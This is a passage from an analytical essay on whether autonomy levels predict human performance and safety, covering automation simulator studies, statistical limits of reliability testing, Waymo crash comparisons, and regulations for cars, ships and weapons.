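The same researchers had reached similar conclusions from other simulator studies, described in the slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when equipment failed. The researchers flagged 17 of 144 cases as ones where operators had probably lost track of what was happening. After plant experts reviewed these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. In another study, automated procedures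 made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. Its participants were mostly engineers working alone, not licensed crews.

A third study, from 1998, raises a more basic problem, which is that a level can't predict anything about complex work if experts can't assign it consistently. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classifications from records of how often, and for how long, automatic devices and people had acted. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they applied to the records.

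### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues welcomed a study of professionals but denied that it tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns automation that stops working or gives bad advice. They objected that a valve in the plant had failed, not the procedure software. Software that keeps working while a crew deals with a broken valve may well help the crew, and more automation may help further.

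The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether automation had helped the crews in normal conditions, which is half of the supposed trade-off.

The measure of awareness was also doubtful. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection seems right, although the 2014 meta-analysis also relied partly on indirect signs of awareness, such as whether people noticed bad advice.

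Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. In reply, the two researchers added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no effect on response time or performance. They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94%, but power depends on the size of the effect being tested for, and they could still have missed a smaller one.

Finally, the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they felt less involved and thought that they and the automation worked together less well. The researchers reported a larger effect on rated cooperation than on awareness (0.41 against 0.30). They gave the ratings little weight because performance hadn't changed, and later suggested that the operators might have been reacting to unfamiliar software. That is possible, but it's hard to justify trusting the operators' judgements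 about plant measurements while discounting their judgements about the automation.

The study shows that designers can't assume the lumberjack effect will appear whenever a professional crew gets more automation and something goes wrong, but it doesn't refute the effect.

### What counts as a failure?

The same two researchers took up the objection about the valve in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that very narrow or very broad definitions of automation failure limit what models of human performance can explain, and they use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definitions. They distinguish three main types of failure. In the first, a component of the automation breaks or contains a programming error. In the second, the automation works as designed but receives false information or meets a situation its designers didn't plan for. In the third, the people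 who have to work with the automation can't see what it is doing.

In the 737 MAX crashes, MCAS worked as specified but acted on a false reading. If only broken automation counts as an automation failure, a theory of such failures does not cover those crashes.

The valve in the simulator is a less clear case. Because it hadn't closed, the procedure software couldn't move on to its next step, so the crew lost some of the software's help. According to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), operators regard any loss of automatic support as a failure, whatever caused it. But the software stopped without misleading anyone. The simulator study tested a realistic failure, though probably one that is easier to handle than a system that does the wrong thing with no sign of uncertainty.

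The article drew 15 commentaries. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) discusses the limits of the concept as people define the system more broadly. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that specialists in human performance should focus on how the display shows what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but still causes problems. Two machines with the same autonomy level could differ greatly in how their displays show this.

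One critic accepted that the valve failure was realistic but thought it stopped being a surprise after the first scenario. The two researchers replied that crews still varied widely in whether and when they thought of using the block valve. But people tend to be bad at detecting a first failure and better at detecting later ones, so an experiment that repeats failures may underestimate the danger of a rare one.

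Experiments also concentrate on a few kinds of failure. Two commentators reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that tested automation that worked as designed but received bad information or operated outside its intended conditions. Laboratory experiments therefore provide little evidence about failures like those of the 737 MAX.

### Evidence since the meta-analysis

The lumberjack effect has appeared again in simple settings. For *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) built a simulated chemical plant that psychology students could learn to run quickly. More automation improved performance in normal conditions, but reduced awareness and worsened performance during faults. Letting people choose which of four tasks to automate worked better than a fixed intermediate level of automation in normal conditions,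 but no better during faults.

*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) compared two neighbouring levels in an experiment where students worked alone through an emergency procedure in a simulated nuclear plant. In one condition, the automation acted only when the students told it to. In the other, it ran by itself except in particular circumstances, while the students approved critical decisions and could intervene. This is close to the difference between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

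The students' average rating for overall workload was slightly higher at the higher level of automation (25 out of 100 compared with 22), although more automation should have reduced it. This difference could easily be chance, but they also felt significantly more time pressure (28 compared with 19), perhaps because the procedure no longer waited for them. However, they responded faster to a second task, which suggests that they had more attention to spare. Whether automation appears to raise or lower workload can therefore depend on how one measures it.

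Both levels may still be easier than working by hand. Students in an earlier experiment without automation rated their overall workload at 31, though they worked in crews of three on a similar but not identical task. Students who scored higher on a general questionnaire about trust tended to trust this system more, with correlations of 0.37 at the lower level and 0.43 at the higher one. The study gives no results for how well the students coped when the automation failed.

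Driving studies are also inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies find a marked increase in glances away from the road when a car is partly automated, while others do not. Findings on workload also conflict.

Outside the simulator, the evidence is mostly accident reports. In one list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, the crew had lost track of the situation in 58% of cases. This shows that experienced professionals are vulnerable, but not that a higher autonomy level makes them more so, because the list leaves out flights on which the crew dealt with a failure successfully. Testing for an effect of level would require knowing how often crews faced failures at each level and how often they recovered.

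It's also unclear how far the results extend to people without training. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (Pak, 2026) argues that researchers have established the lumberjack effect only among trained operators doing well-defined tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning complain that most participants were students. Both criticisms can be right, because those students had usually practised one narrow task, which gave them more training than the general public but less experience than professionals.

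### What a designer can infer

If a machine chooses the action, designers have good reason to suspect that people will be slower or worse at taking over, and should test whether they are. The evidence for this problem is weaker if the machine only gathers and analyses information. Designers can therefore use autonomy levels to help decide what to test first, but not as a substitute for testing.

Even a reliable lumberjack effect wouldn't make the lower level safer. Suppose a control room handles 100,000 disturbances, and the automation fails in 100 of them. A designer is choosing between automation that recommends an action and automation that takes it (the figures are illustrative):

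| | Machine recommends | Machine acts |
|---|---|---|
| Routine disturbances handled badly | 1% | 0.1% |
| Automation failures from which the crew doesn't recover | 5% | 20% |
| Routine mistakes | 999 | 100 |
| Unrecovered failures | 5 | 20 |

As the lumberjack effect predicts, the crew is four times as likely to fail when the machine acts as when it only recommends. But there are far fewer mistakes overall, so automating the action is better if every mistake is equally serious. If an unrecovered failure does more than about 60 times as much harm as a routine mistake, the machine should only recommend. The choice therefore depends partly on the size of each effect, which the meta-analysis doesn't give because it used rankings.

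Someone approving a system has an easier task than a researcher looking for a general law, because the approver is judging only that system. Tests can measure how often the system's operators recover from a particular failure within the time available, and the safety case can use that figure.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test of the lumberjack effect would use professional crews and at least two jobs, perhaps running a reactor and controlling air traffic. For each job, engineers would build three versions of the automation with displays of similar quality: one that analyses the situation, one that recommends an action, and one that acts unless the crew stops it. Independent experts would assign each version an autonomy level beforehand, to check whether they agreed.

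Each crew would use one version long enough to get used to it working. The crew would then face one unexpected problem: the automation stops, acts on a false reading, or keeps working while part of the plant breaks. The researchers would measure routine performance, recovery from the problem and awareness, which they could test by pausing the simulator and asking the crew about the plant's current state.

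The test would support using autonomy levels to predict performance if moving from recommending to acting improved routine work and worsened recovery by similar amounts in both jobs. If the result depended mainly on the job or the kind of failure, a level would be a poor guide to how people perform. A further round could vary the quality of the displays to show whether a good display can remove the effect.

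The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the recovery rate from 95% to 80%, researchers would need about 75 crews for each version they compared, and each crew could face only one surprise. If they measured response times instead, and two versions differed by a full standard deviation, about 17 crews for each would be enough. That is still 34 crews, more than four times as many as in the 2020 study, to compare two versions for one job and one kind of failure.

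## Can testing show that a required behaviour is reliable enough?

Getting a large enough sample is hard when testing machines, as it is when testing crews. The waste-store robot may fail to stop for a person no more than once in 10,000 entries, and an approver will want to know how many successful tests would show that it meets this limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose the robot fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An unreliable robot would almost certainly fail at least once in a long test, so a clean record rules out high values of *p*. To find the highest plausible value, a tester sets the probability of a clean record to 5%:

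(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure probability. If the true value were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The true value may be far lower, but the test can't show that. In practice, testers following the rule run enough trials that a system at the limit would fail about three times on average.

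After 1,000 patrols without a failure, or four years of work, the limit is 3 in 1,000. That is good enough for some of the robot's requirements but not for others:

| Tolerated failures | Failure-free trials needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 incomplete patrol in 50 | 150 patrols | 7 months |
| 1 stranding in 2,000 patrols | 6,000 patrols | 24 years |
| 1 failure to stop in 10,000 entries by people | 30,000 entries | 500 hours, with one staged entry a minute |
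| 1 collision in 100,000 encounters | 300,000 encounters | 30 years of ordinary patrols |
| 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | Over 340 years, with 1,000 aircraft always in the air |

Testing for a rate of one failure in 10,000 demands is tedious but feasible if testers can create the demands. The designers of Sizewell B claimed this rate for its computer-based protection system. Testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the rate in the last row, the aviation limit derived from accident rates in the 1960s.

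Even a robot that just meets the requirement, failing on average once in 10,000 entries, has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only once in about 285,000 entries, which is 28 times better than the requirement. If it fails once during the test, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the team needs 47,000 entries instead of 30,000. If the team corrects the fault, strictly speaking it has to start counting again, because the corrected robot is a different one.

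### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour flight, or an average of one failure in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

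Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the tester has no prior view and the program runs for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours is

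*t*/(*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. A tester would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failure before believing that it has even a 50% chance of lasting another billion. Littlewood and Strigini also considered good development practice, formal proof and experience with similar products, but didn't think any of these could justify such a strong claim.

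Tests of a practical length can't distinguish a program that will never fail from one that will fail once in 10 million hours. Neither paper shows that software can't be as reliable as required, and a short program may have no faults at all.

### The 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), of the US research institute RAND, applied the same calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance that a fleet would have to drive without a death is

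3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so the test would take 12.5 years and would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet.

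Jenihhin and colleagues also cite a figure of billions of miles, and think the approach applies to safety-critical autonomous systems of any size.

Testing for less serious outcomes takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which a fleet could test by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. Driverless cars have now driven far more than that, and one company's published total is close to 275 million miles.

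### What Waymo's cars have shown

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the US, publishes its mileage and crash data. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Among the 11 crash types it examines, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper by the same team, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than for human drivers.

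Waymo has since used the same methods to extend the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The following counts come from its published reductions, and the ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the counts:

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
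| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts but not for errors in the human figures. For example, Waymo corrects the human injury-crash figure by assuming that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The airbag figures have no such correction and still show a reduction of 82%, so underreporting can't explain most of the difference.

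The human crash rate must also count crashed vehicles, because Waymo's does. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it should.

An outside team has found a smaller but still substantial reduction. For their preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They estimated that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which published the work, reports 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, which implies a 95% interval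 of roughly 59% to 75% for the reduction. Injury crashes were down by 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The team still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers its 271.3 million miles too few for a significant result. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance at the national rate. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be about 4 million miles short of the distance needed to pass Kalra and Paddock's test. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million.

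The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five urban areas. A death in a crash involving a driverless car may also have little to do with how the car drove. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in which another car hit the man first. The count will partly measure other people's driving unless such deaths are excluded, which requires a judgement about fault.

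The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. But to estimate the fall in deaths from the fall in serious injuries, an analyst has to assume that seriously injured people are as likely to die in Waymo's crashes as in human drivers' crashes. That may be wrong if the mix of crashes is different. For example, Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected of human drivers, though that difference isn't statistically significant.

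### What a clean record assumes

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same.

The robot's patrols violate the first assumption. On 1,000 patrols it stops for obstacles 40,000 times, which seems to put an upper limit of about 1 in 13,000 on its failure rate. But most of those obstacles are the same containers, approached from the same direction every night. If there are only 40 different encounters, the limit is closer to 1 in 13. The team would learn much more from moving the containers, changing the lighting and adding objects that the scanner might miss.

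Crash rates for cars vary widely by location. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A good record in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence about San Francisco, and neither city gets enough snow for testing there to show how the cars would handle a northern winter. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

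Mileage can also hide a failure in one behaviour. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the road. These incidents barely affect the crash rate, because a car that passes a school bus illegally usually hits nobody. To check whether the cars obey this rule, an approver would have to count the times they met a stopped bus rather than the miles they drove.

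The same case shows why the count of encounters without a violation has to restart when the system changes. Waymo recalled its software and said in November 2025 that every affected car had the correction. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, most of the violations happened after that, and it has opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. To show that the new software breaks the rule less than once in 10,000 encounters, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without a violation, all after the last relevant change.

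A software update may therefore invalidate earlier evidence. An update to the map colours on the passenger's screen probably doesn't affect the car's braking, while a retrained vision model might change how the car responds to anything. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so they added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, one release would have to stay unchanged for 16 months for the cars to drive Kalra and Paddock's distance.

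Combined figures can show that Waymo's service has been safer than human driving so far, but not that next month's software will be. Waymo accepts this and uses a safety case to decide whether to release new software, then checks the crash data afterwards to see whether the process works.

### Getting by with fewer trials

A team can reduce the number of trials by staging rare situations. If a situation comes up once in 1,000 patrols, the robot would need 300,000 ordinary patrols to encounter it 300 times, but the team can stage it 300 times instead. If the robot never fails in those trials, its failure rate in that situation is at most 1 in 100, so the situation adds at most 1 failure in 100,000 patrols. The team can repeat this for each kind of situation and add up the results. But the total is only as accurate as the estimates of how often each situation occurs, and a situation missing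 from the list adds an unknown amount.

Simulators make such tests easier to run. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic instead of replaying a fixed list of scenarios. In about 6,000 simulated episodes, the open-source driving system Autoware Universe had an estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, around 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. The system received perfect information about traffic lights and nearby objects, so the episodes tested its planning but not its perception. A real car could crash more often because it fails to detect a pedestrian. The estimate also depends on how closely the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

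Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the human drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it doesn't cover any new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

Evidence gathered before testing can also help. A team that has proved the robot's stopping logic and reviewed its design has some reason to trust it before the first trial. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the team use that confidence while assuming as little as possible. Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

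In a simple version, the assessors state only one belief: they have confidence *θ* that the failure probability is no higher than some very low value *ε*. They don't say how likely any other value is, so the method picks the least favourable possibility. That is a system whose failure probability is exactly *ε* if they are right and only just worse than the requirement *p* if they are wrong. After *n* trials without a failure, their confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

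*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose the requirement is 1 failure in 10,000 entries, and *ε* is 1 in 100,000:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free entries needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

Assessors who start with 90% confidence need less than a third of the usual 30,000 entries, while those who start with 50% get no reduction. The method is conservative about everything except this starting confidence, *θ*, and nobody has a reliable way to derive a figure such as 90% from a proof and a design review. A developer under pressure to finish has an obvious reason to set it too high.

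Using two different channels could save even more testing, but only if they fail independently, as with the aircraft's pitch computers. If each channel fails no more than once in 100 demands, which 300 trials can show, an independent pair fails no more than once in 10,000. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 separately written versions of the same program, and versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Butler and Finelli point out that measuring how often two versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the pair, which is again 30,000 trials for a pair that must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Pairing different technologies, as at Sizewell B, gives better grounds for assuming independence, but those grounds are an engineering argument rather than a measurement.

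The remaining option is to approve the system on weaker evidence and monitor it in service. A large fleet in real use provides many realistic trials, but it exposes the public to the risk that the test was meant to measure, and the data may be poor. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. Of these, 736 were usable, and only 22% of the usable incidents might have been serious enough for a person to report to the police. The team judged this by reading each account, a method it calls unsustainable as fleets grow.

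Monitoring also requires someone to count the trials, but the US has no national requirement for operators of driverless cars to report their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it doesn't need mileage data. This comparison can show that driverless cars have relatively few crashes of a certain type, but an operator with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

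### Levels leave the figure unstated

Giving a system an autonomy level doesn't avoid any of this. Fisher and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to perform all intended tasks with no human intervention required at any time. Taken literally, that describes a system that never fails, which no test can show. A more sensible reading allows rare failures, but the definition sets no limit on their rate, so whoever approves a system on this basis still accepts some failure rate without having to state it.

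Waymo's and Cruise's cars were both at level 4. Cruise closed its driverless programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other level 4 operators published little or no mileage. The operators' shared level does not show whether their crash rates were similar.

A behaviour requirement states a reliability figure but is not evidence that the system meets it. The robot's table allows one collision in 100,000 encounters. Even if every encounter on its first 1,000 patrols were independent, the record would support only 1 in 13,000. At 10,000 encounters a year, that could mean a collision about every 16 months instead of every ten years. The site can stage more tests, or slow the robot down until touching a container does no damage, in which case 1 in 13,000 may be good enough. Until then, the safety case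 should claim the figure that the tests support.

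## What rules for cars, ships and weapons use

A reliability figure can help an approver decide whether a system may operate, but it doesn't establish who is to blame for a rare failure. Defenders of autonomy levels think the law needs categories to settle that. Most categories in the rules for cars, ships and weapons classify people's duties or a machine's uses, not its degree of autonomy, and permission to operate depends mainly on the system's behaviour.

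### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility without using SAE's levels. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can use that feature to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A feature that needs a watchful driver therefore fails the test. The result also depends on location and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways but fail on country lanes.

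An authorisation has to state where and when the feature may drive, how someone switches it on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", as the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers explain in *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so. While the feature is engaged, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for that instead. The user-in-charge still has a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. If the feature needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

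These categories don't match SAE's levels. According to the official explanation quoted in Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a feature needs a user-in-charge if it can drive for only part of a journey. A motorway feature that can always bring the car to a safe stop without help would be SAE level 4, but in Britain it would still need a user-in-charge, because somebody has to drive the rest of the journey.

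The Law Commission's consultation produced no majority on how safe the cars should be. The Act settles the question by requiring the government's safety principles to aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is hard to check because crash statistics cover all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a fleet could be safer than the average driver and still less safe than a careful and competent one.

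Most of the scheme isn't in force yet. The official online text marks Part 1 of the Act, which contains the test, as "prospective", and the government has said it aims to implement the whole scheme in the second half of 2027.

### Ten seconds to take over

The UN's regulation on automated lane keeping has been in force since 2021, and it is mostly a list of behaviours. It covers motorway-style roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions. One of its rules concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in. The car must avoid a collision if, as the other vehicle enters the lane, the time to collision is more than

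*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the robot's stopping-distance formula divided by speed, with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the car is 10 metres per second faster, it must cope with any gap of more than about 12 metres.

The regulation treats the human fallback in the same way. When the car reaches the end of the motorway or detects a fault, the following happens:

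1. The car issues a transition demand, which is a request to take over, and keeps driving.
2. Within four seconds it adds a warning that the person can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
3. If nobody has taken over after at least 10 seconds, it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure it may start this at once.

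At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed allowed, a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop. The car must also keep checking that the person is available, based on at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, within the previous 30 seconds. A tester can time each of these steps without knowing the car's autonomy level. But the manoeuvre may end with the car stationary in a motorway lane, which Dstl gave as an example of a dangerous stop.

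A list like this is feasible for motorways but not for a driverless taxi in a city. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the same UN forum adopted a broader regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, which requires a safety case and a safety management system. The regulation's companion text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor their cars after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on such evidence than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. New UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so this one could not have applied before the very end of 2026.

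The law firm Sidley also points out, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that the companion text sets no single performance threshold. The broader approach covers situations that nobody could list in advance. However, two national authorities could disagree about whether the same safety case is good enough, which is much less likely with a fixed requirement such as a 10-second wait.

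### How removing the driver raises the requirement

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, shows most clearly how a human's role changes a requirement. Engineers rate each dangerous malfunction for the severity of the injuries it could cause, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and its controllability. Controllability is the share of drivers, or of other people at risk, who could prevent the harm:

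- C1: at least 99% could
- C2: at least 90% could
- C3: fewer than 90% could

The three ratings together give an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Suppose the steering stops following a bend on a busy motorway, which could kill someone and could happen on almost any drive. The controllability ratings in this example are illustrative:

| Who could correct the steering? | Controllability | Integrity level | Target for dangerous hardware failures |
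|---|---|---|---|
| A driver who is holding the wheel | C1 | B | Below 1 in 10 million hours |
| A driver who is watching the road with hands off the wheel | C2 | C | Below 1 in 10 million hours |
| A passenger who is reading, or nobody | C3 | D | Below 1 in 100 million hours |

The steering hardware may be identical in all three cars, with only what the people are doing changed. The difference between SAE's levels 2 and 3 therefore affects the engineering, as defenders of levels would expect. But under the standard, that effect depends on how many people could control a particular failure, which can differ between two level 2 cars.

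The stricter level doesn't fully replace a very good driver. If hardware at level B fails once in 10 million hours and drivers catch 99% of the failures, one failure in a billion hours goes uncorrected. If hardware at level D fails once in 100 million hours and nobody can catch the failures, the uncorrected rate is ten times higher. Level D also requires more rigorous development, but nobody can say how much that reduces the difference. Because C3 covers everything below 90%, a car whose driver would catch 85% of failures gets the same rating as a car with nobody inside.

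The evidence for a controllability rating can be thin. The standard accepts a test in which all 20 drivers cope as adequate support for a C2 rating. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that result shows with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of drivers could cope. To show 90% at the same confidence, 29 drivers would all have to cope, and to show 99%, 299 would.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it doesn't apply when a car works as designed but misinterprets its sensor data. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases.

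### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and reported the following year.

The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians who walk across the road away from a crossing.

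With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to keep false alarms from causing violent braking, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. But the system gave no audible warning until the delay was over, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had spent much of the trip looking at a phone and began to steer only at the last moment.

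The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

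An autonomy level would have been misleading here, because under J3016 a test car intended to be driverless could be level 4 even while its emergency response depended on a person. A behaviour requirement would have been more useful, such as a rule that the car must brake for any object that might enter its path, however the software classifies it. At about 43 miles per hour, the car could have stopped in roughly 45 metres, including a second to react. Testing it against this rule on a track would have exposed the fault.

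### What happened to the four degrees for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) defined four degrees of autonomy in 2018 for a review of its existing rules:

- Degree one: a crewed ship with some automated processes
- Degree two: a remotely controlled ship with a crew on board
- Degree three: a remotely controlled ship without a crew
- Degree four: a ship that makes its own decisions

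The IMO did not intend the degrees as a hierarchy, and it accepted that a ship might operate at several of them during one voyage. The degrees also combine who makes the decisions with whether anyone is on board, so a ship that navigates itself while its crew sleeps below doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. The code, which applies to cargo ships, took effect on 1 July but isn't mandatory, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032, Cyprus Mail reports in *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships* describes at least two years of voluntary use first, which resembles the gradual introduction that Barker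 and colleagues recommend.

The code doesn't seem to be organised around the four degrees. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft, describes just two kinds of ship, remotely operated and autonomous. The draft covers both even with a crew on board, so whether the code applies no longer depends on the distinction between degrees two and three.

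The code is goal-based, meaning it sets results and leaves shipowners some choice of how to achieve them. The overall goal is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Many existing maritime rules, however, were written for ships with a crew. The international collision regulations, for example, require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". An approver has to decide whether cameras and microphones can do that, and how well they must do it.

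Whatever the kind of ship, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board, as PortCalls reports in *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*. A court will therefore know whom to ask first. But a master ashore who loses the radio link can't control the ship, so the rule will be fair only if the ship behaves well enough without the link.

### Weapons that select their own targets

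The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, relies more explicitly on categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if operators can also stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

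Some weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The category only partly determines which ones, as these illustrative examples show:

| Weapon | Who selects the target? | Is senior review required? |
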